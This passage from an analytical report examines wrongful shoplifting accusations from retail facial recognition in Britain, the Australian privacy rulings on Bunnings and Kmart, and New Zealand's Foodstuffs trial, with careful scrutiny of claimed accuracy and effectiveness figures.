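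In a similar case, also from 2025, staff escorted Danielle Horan out of two Home Bargains stores in Manchester because of a false report that she had stolen toilet roll. Biometric Update's *Facewatch comes under the public eye again* reports that Facewatch later confirmed she had paid for it. Because the shops shared an entry, a mistake at one store could lead staff at another to eject her, even if they made no mistake of their own.

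Ian Clayton, 67, had to leave a Home Bargains in Chester in February 2026. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that he later found out somebody had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. This was probably another bad entry. An employee may have picked the wrong customer from footage of a real theft, but the published accounts don't specify the mistake. Fisher said that the cases in the press "relate to human error" and that such mistakes were "extremely rare".

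Some false entries may be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that a former security guard at a shop using Facewatch has alleged that shops listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". One person's account does not show how common the practice is. But a witness statement is poor protection against it, because a guard with a grudge can write a convincing one.

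### When staff approach the wrong customer

In early 2026, three employees approached Warren Rajah, who was not on the watchlist, in the Sainsbury's supermarket at Elephant and Castle in London. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, reports that one of them looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to her colleagues, and they told him to leave. Sainsbury's said that the alert was about somebody else and that staff had approached the wrong person. Facewatch confirmed that it had no alerts or incidents associated with him.

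If that is right, the entry and the software may both have been correct, and staff made the mistake when they used the phone to identify the customer.

The case at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, also in London, is harder to classify. On 6 August 2026 Matt Arnold, 46, had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service checkout and was waiting for an employee to approve some alcohol. Two managers came over and told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Arnold recalled an employee saying that "the AI" had identified him. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* quotes Facewatch as saying that it had sent "a correct alert", which the shop then mishandled. Sainsbury's also blamed human error.

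Arnold told the Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sainsbury's Store Pauses Facial Recognition After False Shoplifting Claim*, that on his way out he saw a CCTV monitor showing his own face inside a red circle. This casts doubt on the obvious reading, that the alert was about someone else, as in Rajah's case. The circle may have come from a different camera system, or staff may have selected his picture by mistake. The alert may also have been about Arnold, and "correct" only in that he matched a watchlist entry that was itself wrong. The companies could settle this by explaining whose face was on the watchlist entry and whose was in the live image. Their public statements include neither, so the case is classed as staff error only on the companies' word.

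None of the five looks like a false alert in the strict sense. Such alerts may not be rare, though, because staff should catch some of them before they say anything, and these are only the cases that reached the press. An earlier case may have been a false alert. Biometric Update reports that Facewatch's system wrongly flagged a 19-year-old woman, and Big Brother Watch sued the company in 2024.

### What it took to clear a name

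Long and Clayton both had to use a subject access request, a formal demand for a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about someone. According to SmarterArticles, Clayton rang the number on a Facewatch poster and heard a recorded instruction to send an email. He got no answers by phone or email, and only the access request confirmed the error. Long got the CCTV footage and had himself removed from the watchlist, but the companies still had not told him why he was on it when Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO. According to the complaint, the response to his request left out the incident report, the document he most needed to contest.

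Rajah had to send the face-matching company Facewatch a photograph of himself and a picture of his passport to find out that it held nothing on him. Facewatch says in its notice that it deletes proof of identity once it has verified the person. Neither shop explained to Horan why staff had removed her. Arnold had the easiest time, because Sainsbury's head office contacted him the next day to apologise.

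The shoppers were offered small sums. B&M offered Long a £25 voucher, which he rejected as an insult. Rajah was offered £75, according to SmarterArticles. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that Arnold received £150 and gave it to a food bank.

People can also use these routes only after somebody accuses them. Nobody tells people when a shop adds them to the watchlist, so the first sign is usually an employee asking them to leave. A customer who does not return within the year may never know. Customers might at least learn that the shop uses face matching from a notice, but Big Brother Watch alleges that the automatic doors at Long's B&M hid the notice there. Long, who has continuing mental health problems, worries that other vulnerable people could not manage the process he went through.

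The companies have responded to complaints by acting on a single employee or shop. In Long's case, Facewatch suspended one user. Sainsbury's says that when a customer complains, it asks Facewatch to stop sending alerts to that store while it investigates and, if necessary, retrains staff. It did this at East Dulwich. The pause stops further harm from a shop that may have a problem, but if the fault lies in training or instructions that all branches share, the other branches will keep making the same mistake.

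Long's complaint led to a new investigation. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reported on 13 February that the ICO was investigating B&M and had told Long it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. In April, in reply to an information request, the ICO refused to confirm or deny whether it had corresponded with Facewatch in the previous 12 months (*IC-493213-P6T4*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no outcome of the B&M investigation appears to be public.

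The ICO's reprimand of the Home Office in November 2026 suggests what the regulator might look for. It concerned a system that border staff use to check travellers against a watchlist. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (ICO, 2026) describes how a dedicated team corrected errors in real time until the system changed in October 2024. After that, only the bodies that owned the data could correct it, and staff had no dedicated way to report errors to them. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make the changes. The ICO found a breach of the accuracy requirements, which its 2022 findings on Facewatch had not included. The two cases are only partly alike, because Facewatch does have a contact address and did remove Long. But the ICO treated a poor process for correcting errors as a breach in its own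 right, and shoppers have complained of much the same thing.

### Is the system 99.98% accurate?

Facewatch and Sainsbury's both answer criticism by saying that the system is 99.98% accurate. Carroll reports that Facewatch sent over 50,000 alerts in April 2026. If the figure means that 99.98% of alerts are correct, then

wrong alerts per month = 50,000 × 0.0002 = 10

That would be about 120 a year across the whole network, an impressively low number. But "accuracy" might instead describe visitors. If the software raises a false alert for 0.02% of the people who walk in, the number of wrong alerts depends on how many people that is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 shops each have 2,000 visitors a day, which makes 30 million visits in a 30-day month:

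wrong alerts per month = 30,000,000 × 0.0002 = 6,000

About 12% of the 50,000 alerts would then be wrong, 600 times as many as on the first reading. On a third reading, the figure is the share of all visitors whom the software classifies correctly, including the millions it rightly ignores. A high score would then be easy to reach. If 50,000 of the 30 million visits were by people on the list, a system that never sent an alert would still be right about 99.8% of the time.

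Sainsbury's statement does not show which reading is right. The first is possible, because two algorithms and a strict threshold could make the alerts that reach shops very reliable.

The 99.98% figure also depends on who decides whether an alert was correct. SmarterArticles describes it as an operational claim about matches that Facewatch judges itself, not the result of an independent test. Facewatch's analysts can compare two images, and shops can report "no match". But if a shop employee accepts a wrong match and the analysts also miss it, the alert counts as correct, for the same reason that a wrongful ejection looked like a success in Rite Aid's records.

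Even a perfect face match would not show whether the customer had done anything wrong. Long and Horan were the people in their entries, so their alerts were presumably correct matches. The alert that led staff to Rajah was presumably correct too, if it was about another customer who was on the list. Facewatch also calls the East Dulwich alert correct. Quite possibly, none of the five cases counts towards the 0.02%, so the companies can quote that figure after every wrongful accusation without contradicting themselves.

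Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that over the past year it had been in contact with 21 innocent people whom shops had wrongly flagged. That count doesn't confirm Facewatch's figure, which works out to 120 wrong alerts a year on the first reading, because the 21 include people whom the software identified correctly, and many others may have left quietly without complaining. A more useful figure would be the share of all entries that Facewatch has removed because the accusation was false. Facewatch presumably has at least the number of removals, since it has to delete the entries.

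The average could also hide differences between groups. Carroll cites research by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's official measurement institute, which found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Those figures come from a test of police software, so they do not show how Facewatch's algorithms perform.

### What retailers say they gain

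Biometric Update reports that recorded thefts from shops in England and Wales passed half a million in a year for the first time, and shop staff also face violence. Sainsbury's says that its trials of Facewatch cut theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour by 46%, and that 92% of identified offenders did not return. Retail Gazette reports that, because of these results, Sainsbury's plans to add Facewatch to up to 150 more stores before Christmas 2026; 55 already had it.

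Some benefit is plausible, because a shop that recognises a repeat thief at the door can act before the next theft, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. SmarterArticles describes the 46% as a fall in logged incidents, which depends on what staff choose to log. Press reports of the trials also don't compare the results with those of similar stores that lacked the system. If Sainsbury's chose stores where crime was unusually high, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Some thieves may also have moved to other retailers, which would help Sainsbury's but not retailers as a whole.

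The 92% is even harder to interpret. Sainsbury's would need to know how many offenders stay away from stores without face matching, since many thieves may never visit the same branch twice. If it relies on the cameras to tell who came back, anyone who returned with their face covered would count as deterred. So would an innocent person on the list who was too upset to return. Long told Shipton he had not been back to B&M since staff threw him out, so he would also count as deterred by this measure.

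The expansion would increase the number of Sainsbury's stores with face matching from 55 to about 200. Two wrongful ejections from the 55 stores became public between February and August 2026. At the same rate per store, 200 stores would produce around seven public cases in a similar period, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate and the true number of wrongful ejections is unknown.

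## What did the Australian cases examine and leave unmeasured?

The Australian cases against Bunnings and Kmart examined whether a retailer may scan every customer's face without consent. Neither established how often the retailer accused the wrong person. They did show how the two companies chose face matching, how people got onto their watchlists and what the companies never wrote down.

Under Australia's Privacy Act, a face image collected to identify people automatically is "sensitive information", which a company generally needs consent to collect. Neither retailer had consent. Both relied on an exception for a company that has reason to suspect unlawful activity affecting its business and reasonably believes it needs the information to take appropriate action. Bunnings also relied on an exception for serious threats to health or safety. Much of the argument was about how necessary the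 collection had to be. Under the regulator's guidelines, it must be more than convenient but need not be essential.

### How Bunnings checked its alerts

Bunnings ran face matching in 63 of its Victorian and New South Wales stores for three years from November 2018. The *Bunnings determination*, a summary from the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), puts the number of people scanned at "likely hundreds of thousands".

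Bunnings' watchlist held a few hundred people, with images from its own CCTV and from state police, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. Rite Aid's allegedly held at least tens of thousands. With the same software and threshold, Bunnings' shorter list should produce far fewer false alerts per visitor. Bunnings says the people on it had been banned from a store or had committed theft or abuse, but Pinsent Masons says the criteria also covered suspected conduct. If so, some entries may have been wrong about what the person had done, and comparing two faces would not have revealed that.

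When the software found a match, it alerted a small group of loss prevention staff. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*, an employee compared the CCTV footage with the stored image and, if confident of the match, took further action such as notifying security guards and store managers. At least on paper, then, that employee judged the match before anyone in the store approached the customer, whereas at Rite Aid the alerts went straight to store employees. If there was no match, the system deleted the visitor's data within 4.17 milliseconds on average.

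In October 2025, Bunnings' former security chief, Alex MacDonald, testified that he reviewed false alerts "on a daily basis" but was not worried, because staff double-checked every alert before approaching a customer (Panichi, 2025, *Human touch dealt with FRT 'false positives,' Bunnings tells Australian privacy trial*). This is good evidence that the software made mistakes regularly and that staff caught some of them. It doesn't show how many they missed, because MacDonald could presumably review only the false alerts that somebody had already recognised as false.

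### Why the tribunal overruled the Commissioner

In 2024, Privacy Commissioner Kind found that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting the images without consent. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists further findings, including unclear or missing signs and a lack of relevant staff training. Kind accepted that the technology might reduce violence and theft, but considered it disproportionate to scan thousands of people for that purpose.

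Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to look at the matter afresh, and on 4 February 2026 the tribunal reversed the finding on consent. Like Kind, it asked whether face matching was suitable for the problem, whether the retailer had considered less intrusive alternatives, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit.

Kind and the tribunal reached different answers partly because they defined the problem differently. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, Kind's side argued that the problem was all retail crime at Bunnings, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a watchlist cannot catch. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower definition, repeat offending by known offenders.

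Much of the rest follows from that choice. If the problem is that staff cannot recognise known offenders, software that recognises them is suitable almost by definition, and extra guards or locked cabinets hardly count as alternatives. Still, Bunnings had a reason to concentrate on repeat offenders. InDaily Queensland's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports the company's claim that 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses each year. That figure presumably covers only thieves Bunnings could identify, since it could not know whether an unidentified thief had stolen before.

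The tribunal also set a lower standard of proof. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that Kind had in effect required Bunnings to prove its belief, and had focused on exceptions such as offenders in balaclavas. The tribunal asked only whether Bunnings' belief was "reasonably open" to it, so Bunnings would win even if reasonable people disagreed about whether the scanning was necessary.

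Evidence of violence helped Bunnings at the tribunal, where the manager of its Box Hill store in Melbourne said that threatening or abusive behaviour occurred every two to three days on average. Biometric Update's *Hitachi revealed as Bunnings' facial recognition supplier at OAIC appeal hearing* reports that the OAIC's lawyers disputed the company's claims about rising theft and argued that the number of incidents per store had fallen. But the tribunal accepted that Bunnings faced unusual risks because its stores were very large, had several entrances and sold goods, such as axes, that customers could use as weapons.

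OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition* reports that the tribunal also thought it safer to confront high-risk people as they entered than to challenge someone already holding stolen goods. That is plausible for staff, but it is worse for a wrongly matched customer, because staff at the door act on the match alone, without having seen the customer do anything suspicious that day.

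King & Wood Mallesons says the system's "significant number of matches and alerts" supported Bunnings' belief that it was effective. This is weak evidence by itself, because a bad watchlist entry can also produce many alerts, as some allegedly did at Rite Aid. The tribunal also had better evidence, including case studies and testimony about reduced theft, but it did not have to decide how often the matches were correct. Bunnings now plans to extend the technology to its Australian stores over 18 months, according to iStart's *Facial recognition approval comes with compliance caveats*.

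### The risk assessment Bunnings never wrote

The tribunal upheld Kind's other findings. At first, signs in the stores mentioned only video surveillance. Later signs said that this "may include facial recognition", but did not explain the purpose or the consequences. The privacy policy did not disclose the technology. Bunnings argued that disclosure would alert offenders to its methods, but the tribunal replied that advance notice can deter them.

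The parties agreed that Bunnings had carried out no formal written privacy impact assessment before or during its three-year trial, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The OAIC quotes the tribunal as saying the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. Bunnings pointed to its staff training, access controls, legal advice and internal standards. The tribunal considered these steps ad hoc and reactive, Gilbert + Tobin reports. Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, accepted the criticism of its signs, processes and privacy policy.

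Squire Patton Boggs says that these breaches should be the easiest for a company to fix. That is probably right for compliance, but the missing assessment may be the most important finding in the case for wrongly matched customers. An assessment is the natural place to record what happens after a wrong match, who counts the errors and how many would be too many, though it would not guarantee any of this. The tribunal was concerned with privacy risks, and a company could cover storage and deletion in detail without estimating how many customers it would wrongly confront.

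### How suspicion became a watchlist entry at Kmart

Kmart used face matching against refund fraud, in which people claim money back for goods they never bought. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, describes a system that began in one store in June 2020, reached 28 stores by December 2021 and stopped in July 2022, four days after the regulator opened its investigation.

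Cameras took five or six images of everyone who entered, and again of everyone who came to the returns counter. The software compared each person at the counter with two sets of faces. The first contained everyone who had recently entered that store, so that staff could find footage of the customer arriving. Staff were presumably checking whether the customer had carried the item in, but the public version of the determination omits what they were looking for. The second was a watchlist, shared among the 28 stores, of people suspected of refund fraud.

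Staff checked the footage if a customer asked for a refund in suspicious circumstances, for example without a receipt. If something looked wrong, an employee could add the customer to the watchlist during the check or immediately afterwards. Kmart's loss prevention specialists could also add people later. To be added, a person had to have attempted a fraudulent return, or staff had to reasonably suspect that they had. The system then labelled the customer's face "known" and set off an alert if they came back.

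Being on the watchlist was one of the suspicious circumstances, so a mistaken suspicion on one visit could justify a check on the next, perhaps by an employee in another store who had not seen the original incident. The footage could also mislead, because a customer who had brought a kettle back in a large bag might look much like someone who had brought nothing. Kind noted that Kmart spoke of "detecting" fraud when staff were probably only forming a suspicion of it.

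When Kmart staff refused a refund to someone on the watchlist, they recorded the amount and marked the refund "prevented". Refusing an honest customer would therefore have increased the total for prevented fraud. Rite Aid's records of ejected customers had a similar flaw.

Such a customer would also have struggled to complain. In September 2021, Kmart recorded in its compliance checklist that it had no process for handling complaints about face matching or requests to review a match. It didn't have one until about March 2022, some 21 months after the first store started using the technology. Kmart's staff guide said that "under no circumstances" should employees tell customers about the technology. That instruction was still in the April 2022 version, although Kmart had told stores in October 2021 to put up signs mentioning facial recognition.

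### Why Kind found Kmart's system disproportionate

Kind accepted that refund fraud was a real problem and that the manager behind the trial sincerely believed face matching was necessary. The dispute was over whether that belief was reasonable.

Kind was only partly persuaded that the system was suitable. Kmart had described five ways of committing refund fraud without acceptable proof of purchase, and she found the system suited to three of them, with significant limitations even there. Kind said it had prevented few frauds, but the public version of her decision gives no figures. Kmart said that the pandemic had disrupted the trial and that stores had not always used the system or reported what it prevented. Kmart had planned to review the system's effectiveness after 12 months of continuous use.

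Kind also called the value of the prevented fraud minimal compared with Kmart's annual revenue of A$9.2 billion. This comparison seems unfair to Kmart, because the revenue came from the whole chain, while only about a tenth of its stores had the system, most of them for less than a year. Comparing the prevented fraud with refund fraud in the same stores would have been more informative. Kind did compare the prevented fraud with Kmart's estimate of refund fraud, and considered it small by that measure too.

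Kmart said face matching was the only practical way to manage refund fraud. Kind suggested moving the returns counter to the entrance, tagging goods electronically, employing more loss prevention staff, or requiring a receipt and photo identification. Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. Kind disagreed, because retailers normally combine several security measures and can judge them together.

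Kmart later tried one of these alternatives. Since August 2024 it has required proof of purchase from customers who change their minds, and it told Kind that this had caused a significant rise in aggressive, abusive or threatening behaviour by people seeking refunds. This is a serious objection. Kind replied that refusing a refund can anger customers whatever method staff use, but that only partly answers it, because a receipt rule leads to more refusals, including of honest customers who have lost their receipts.

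Kmart had weaker evidence that it had considered alternatives beforehand. It had adopted face-matching standards from its parent company, Wesfarmers, which also owns Bunnings. The standards required Kmart to weigh the technology against other options. According to Kmart's checklists, the previous loss prevention team "did not hand over any assessments". A new assessment was due in early to mid-2022, but Kind had no evidence that it took place.

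Kind objected mainly to the number of innocent people affected. The fraud took place at the returns counter, but Kmart scanned everybody at the door, including customers who never went near the counter. Kmart argued that its security measures and the short time it kept most of the data limited the intrusion. Kind found the collection unlawful, ordered Kmart not to repeat it and required a public apology. Kmart had 28 days to ask the tribunal for a review, and no review appears to have been reported.

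### Would Kmart have won at the tribunal?

Kind decided the Kmart case about five months before the tribunal ruled on Bunnings, so Kmart did not benefit from the tribunal's more lenient approach.

| | Bunnings | Kmart |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Theft, violence and abuse by repeat offenders | Refund fraud, sometimes with threats or violence |
| People scanned | Likely hundreds of thousands | At least tens of thousands |
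| Data on unmatched visitors | Deleted within milliseconds | Kept for a period not made public |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Alerts, case studies and staff testimony | Few frauds prevented, in a disrupted trial |
| Alternatives | Tribunal: none could identify repeat offenders in the same way | Kind: several, insufficiently explored |
| Collection without consent | Allowed by the tribunal | Unlawful, according to Kind |

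Kmart would probably have had a harder case than Bunnings even if it had also asked the tribunal to define its problem narrowly. Near-instant deletion was important to the tribunal's view that Bunnings' scanning was proportionate, but Kmart's method depended on keeping every visitor's image long enough to check it at the returns counter. Kmart also had less evidence about alternatives, and the tribunal stressed how unusual Bunnings' security problems were.

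### Why neither case produced an error rate

InDaily Queensland reports that the tribunal found Bunnings' system sometimes produced false alerts, which staff reviewed and discarded. Law firms' detailed summaries of the ruling give no figure for how often this happened. In the Kmart determination, Kind mentions the effects on people enrolled for something they had not done, but the public text gives no error rate and describes no individual customer. These sources don't show how common wrongful accusations were at either retailer.

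The cases could be decided without that number. Kind found that Kmart breached the Privacy Act when its cameras captured customers' faces without consent, which would have been a breach even if every match had been correct. The Act has a separate principle on keeping personal information accurate, but neither investigation covered it. The British regulator's 2022 findings on Facewatch did not cover accuracy either. Kind decided the Kmart case without a hearing, relying largely on documents and answers from the company and its vendor, so a customer who had wrongly been refused a refund had no obvious way to give evidence.

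The number of people scanned is uncertain because Kmart kept no record of how many people entered. Kind's figure of tens of thousands was meant to be conservative, but it looks far too low, since even 90,000 people would be only about 3,200 different customers per store over at least seven months. Without a count of visitors, Kmart could not have worked out what share of innocent customers set off an alert, even if it had recorded every false alert.

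It may now be too late to find out whom Kmart wrongly enrolled. Kind ordered Kmart to keep its remaining face-matching records for 12 months after publishing a statement about the case, and then to destroy the personal information in them. If Kmart kept to the timetable, it had probably destroyed the images that could have shown this by late 2026.

Deleting face images quickly protects customers' privacy, but it can also remove the evidence of a mistake. A retailer can avoid most of this conflict by recording the result of each alert without the face. The date, the store, the watchlist entry that triggered the alert and whether the match was correct would be enough to count the false alerts that staff recognised. To find the false alerts that staff accepted as correct, someone would have to recheck a sample of alerts before the images were deleted.

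## What did a New Zealand supermarket group find when it counted errors?

Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets in New Zealand's North Island, ran a seven-month trial of face matching in 2024. The public record shows how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts followed and how many alerts staff confirmed. Less is public about each of the retailers in the earlier cases. Alerts were rare, but it is much less clear how often staff approached an innocent customer, because store notes on about a hundred alerts were incomplete.

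### How the trial worked

The company had used the technology before. O'Shea (2022), in *Facial recognition at 29 Foodstuffs North Island stores*, identified it as the only major New Zealand retailer then using it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, Commissioner Michael Webster recommended a trial so that he could monitor the privacy effects and find out whether face matching reduced serious crime better than less intrusive measures.

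The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, with software from the Australian vendor Vix Vizion. The plan was to compare these stores with others that had no face matching. Foodstuffs paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the results. Webster opened a formal inquiry in April 2024.

Foodstuffs designed its safeguards with feedback from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. According to the office, each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it. Staff could add only people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, and could not add anyone who was under 18 or seemed vulnerable. Two trained employees had to verify each match. *Facing the future*, a summary of the inquiry by the law firm Simpson Grierson, adds that the system deleted unmatched images within a minute, and matched images by midnight if staff took no action. It kept watchlist images for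 two years.

Some of these rules protect accuracy as well as privacy. A store-level watchlist is short, which helps to keep false alerts down, and it prevents distant matches like Rite Aid's alerts in Los Angeles for a face from the Bronx. The rules also make staff less safe, since a violent person barred from one store can walk into the next without setting off an alert. Excluding minors may put staff at even greater risk. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company that also excludes minors, reports in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) that six of its top ten offenders are minors.

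### What the 1,742 alerts show

The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, which produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches.

alerts per million scans = 1,742 ÷ 225.97 ≈ 7.7

share of alerts confirmed = 1,208 ÷ 1,742 ≈ 69%

The total works out at about 42,000 scans per store per day. A supermarket has far fewer customers than that, so the cameras must have scanned most visitors several times. If each store had 4,000 visitors a day (an invented figure), alerts would still be very rare, at roughly one for every 12,000 visits. An average store received about 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days.

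Some of the other 534 alerts may have been correct. An alert might go unconfirmed because the visitor was the wrong person, but also because the two employees could not agree, the customer had already left, or nobody wrote down the result. Precision could therefore be anywhere from about 69% to nearly 100%, or slightly below 69% if staff confirmed some wrong matches. The range would be much wider for Rite Aid, whose records left two thirds of alerts unresolved.

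The 69% also covers the whole trial, although Foodstuffs changed the alert threshold partway through. The share may have been lower before the change than after it.

The company's own figure is more flattering. In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), the company's general counsel, Julian Benefield, said that with 1,742 alerts "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". This seems to be the share of alerts that did not lead staff to approach the wrong person, since it cannot be the share that staff confirmed. If so, it counts every false alert that staff dismissed as a success. That is a fair way to judge the whole process, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

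### Nine mistakes, 13 or 117?

The number of known mistakes rose as people looked more closely. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff confirmed who a customer was only after speaking to them. By December 2024, Scarlatti had found that staff had approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. Webster's inquiry later estimated that the checks on alerts had failed in up to 13 cases.

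The last two figures count slightly different things. The 13 include approaches where staff later found they had the wrong person, and approaches made without two authorised employees first verifying the match. Someone approached without the full check might still have been the right person. The nine cases of mistaken identity could therefore all be among the 13, although the published accounts do not give the overlap.

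Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post by a privacy advocate, draws a much higher figure from the same inquiry report. Mary Sagen adds the alerts with unclear notes and arrives at 117:

| Alerts | Did staff approach the person? | Was it the right person? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 | Yes | No, or two staff had not verified the match |
| 31 | Yes | Not recorded |
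| 73 | Unclear | Unclear |

Sagen first calls these 117 "potential" failures but later drops the qualifier, which overstates the evidence. For 104 of them, the evidence is that the notes are incomplete, and many of those people were probably on the watchlist. Still, the 31 cases are a serious gap, because staff approached a customer and didn't record whether they had the right person.

Scarlatti estimated that staff approached someone after about half of all alerts, or about 870 times. Nine wrong people would be about 1% of those approaches. If all 31 unrecorded approaches and all 13 failed checks also involved the wrong person, the share would be about 5%, and if all 117 did, it would be about 13%. The true figure is probably much closer to 1% than to 13%, but this can't be confirmed from the records. It could even exceed 13%, because some of the confirmed matches may also have been wrong.

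Stores without face matching also accuse the wrong people, since guards there have to recognise offenders from memory. Ideally, the trial would have counted those mistakes too. According to Sagen, the evaluator's best judgement in the inquiry report is that face matching most likely makes false approaches more common, simply because staff approach more people.

### The Rotorua case

The best-known mistake happened at New World Westend in Rotorua on 2 April 2024. Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, was shopping there with her teenage son on the evening of her 47th birthday, the NZ Herald reports. Staff told her she had been "trespassed", the local term for formally banned, for shoplifting. Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024) reports that staff were looking at a phone image of another Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. Solomon showed identification and tried to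 reason with them, but they made her leave, according to 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024).

*Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reports that the store called it a "genuine case of human error". The software seems to have made an error too. Māori data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru says that it scanned Solomon as a match and that her photo was then sent to Australia for checking (Te Ao Māori News, *Māori leaders question Bunnings facial recognition rollout*, 2026). If Taiuru is right about the match, this was a false alert in the strict sense, and none of the five British cases appears to have been one. The check in Australia is harder to explain, because the published safeguards describe verification by trained staff and don't mention sending photos overseas.

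Poor watchlist images may have contributed. Sagen writes that the inquiry listed four factors behind one serious misidentification, including Foodstuffs' failure to check for low-quality images before the trial began. Sagen does not name the incident, but only two misidentifications in the trial were recorded as harmful, so it may well be this one.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrong approaches to a failure in the human process. When staff are supposed to reject every wrong match, any false alert that leads them to approach a customer is almost by definition a human failure. The attribution therefore doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

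Solomon said she felt racially discriminated against, and she took a claim that the technology was discriminatory to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. In December 2024 she said she would continue with the claim, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024). No ruling appears to have been reported since. The consumer organisation Consumer NZ pointed out that the trial did not collect the ethnicity of the people staff misidentified, so it cannot show whether Māori customers were more at risk.

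### What Foodstuffs changed during the trial

After the two harmful misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised its alert threshold from 90% to 92.5%. It also changed watchlist image quality, the rules for checking alerts and staff training. According to the inquiry report, quoted in Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, there were "no further harmful incidents" afterwards.

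That is encouraging, but two incidents are very few to judge by. Even if the changes had no effect and came exactly halfway through the trial, there would be a one in four chance that both incidents fell in the first half. The statement also covers only incidents the inquiry classed as harmful, so staff may have continued to approach the wrong people at times without serious consequences.

Foodstuffs made several changes at once, so nobody can tell which helped most. Webster's office described the new threshold as a 92.5% "likelihood of the images matching", but similarity scores are not probabilities, and the effect of raising the threshold by 2.5 points depends on how this vendor's scores are distributed. Better watchlist images could plausibly have helped more. Making the changes together was still sensible, because a supermarket that has just thrown out an innocent customer should not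 delay three likely improvements to measure the effect of a fourth.

Foodstuffs traced its mistakes to particular settings and procedures and changed them during the trial, which Rite Aid did not do if the FTC's allegations are right. A regulator was monitoring the trial at the time, and Solomon's case was in the national news.

### Did face matching reduce harm by 16%?

Scarlatti estimated that face matching reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or about 100 events such as assaults and abuse. Scarlatti credited half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and half to deterrence. On those figures, staff prevented about 50 events through some 870 approaches, or one for every 17 approaches, which is plausible if the people on the watchlists were violent or threatening.

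The comparison behind the estimate was weaker than planned. Sagen, citing the inquiry report, writes that enthusiasm faded at the stores without face matching and they stopped reporting regularly. The evaluation then relied more on changes in outcomes over time, in stores that had not been randomly assigned. As with the Sainsbury's trials, some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

The missing reports could bias the 16% figure in either direction, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. If the comparison stores recorded a smaller share of their incidents, for example, they would look safer than they were, and face matching would look less effective.

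The estimated number of prevented events has also changed. RNZ (2024) reported that Foodstuffs first announced 130, at a time when Benefield could not give crime figures for the 25 trial stores. Scarlatti's final report put the number at around 100, and Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts it at about 115. It also estimates that 369 serious incidents were avoided by the beginning of July 2026 and that serious harm fell by 13%. The assessment's figures work out at about 16 incidents avoided a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards. The effect may have faded as offenders got used to the cameras, though estimates this uncertain can easily differ by that much.

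Some of the harm may have moved to other stores. Foodstuffs South Island found that incidents fell in its own trial stores but rose in others nearby. If the same happened in the North Island, the fall in the 25 stores overstates the benefit to supermarket workers as a whole.

### Why the Commissioner found the trial lawful

Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He also accepted that face matching had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence.

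Australia's Privacy Commissioner had found similar scanning at Bunnings unlawful the year before. IAPP attributes part of the difference to New Zealand's Act, which focuses on the purpose of collecting information and, unlike Australia's, does not require consent for biometric data. Webster also gave more weight to the rapid deletion of unmatched faces, as the Australian tribunal later did.

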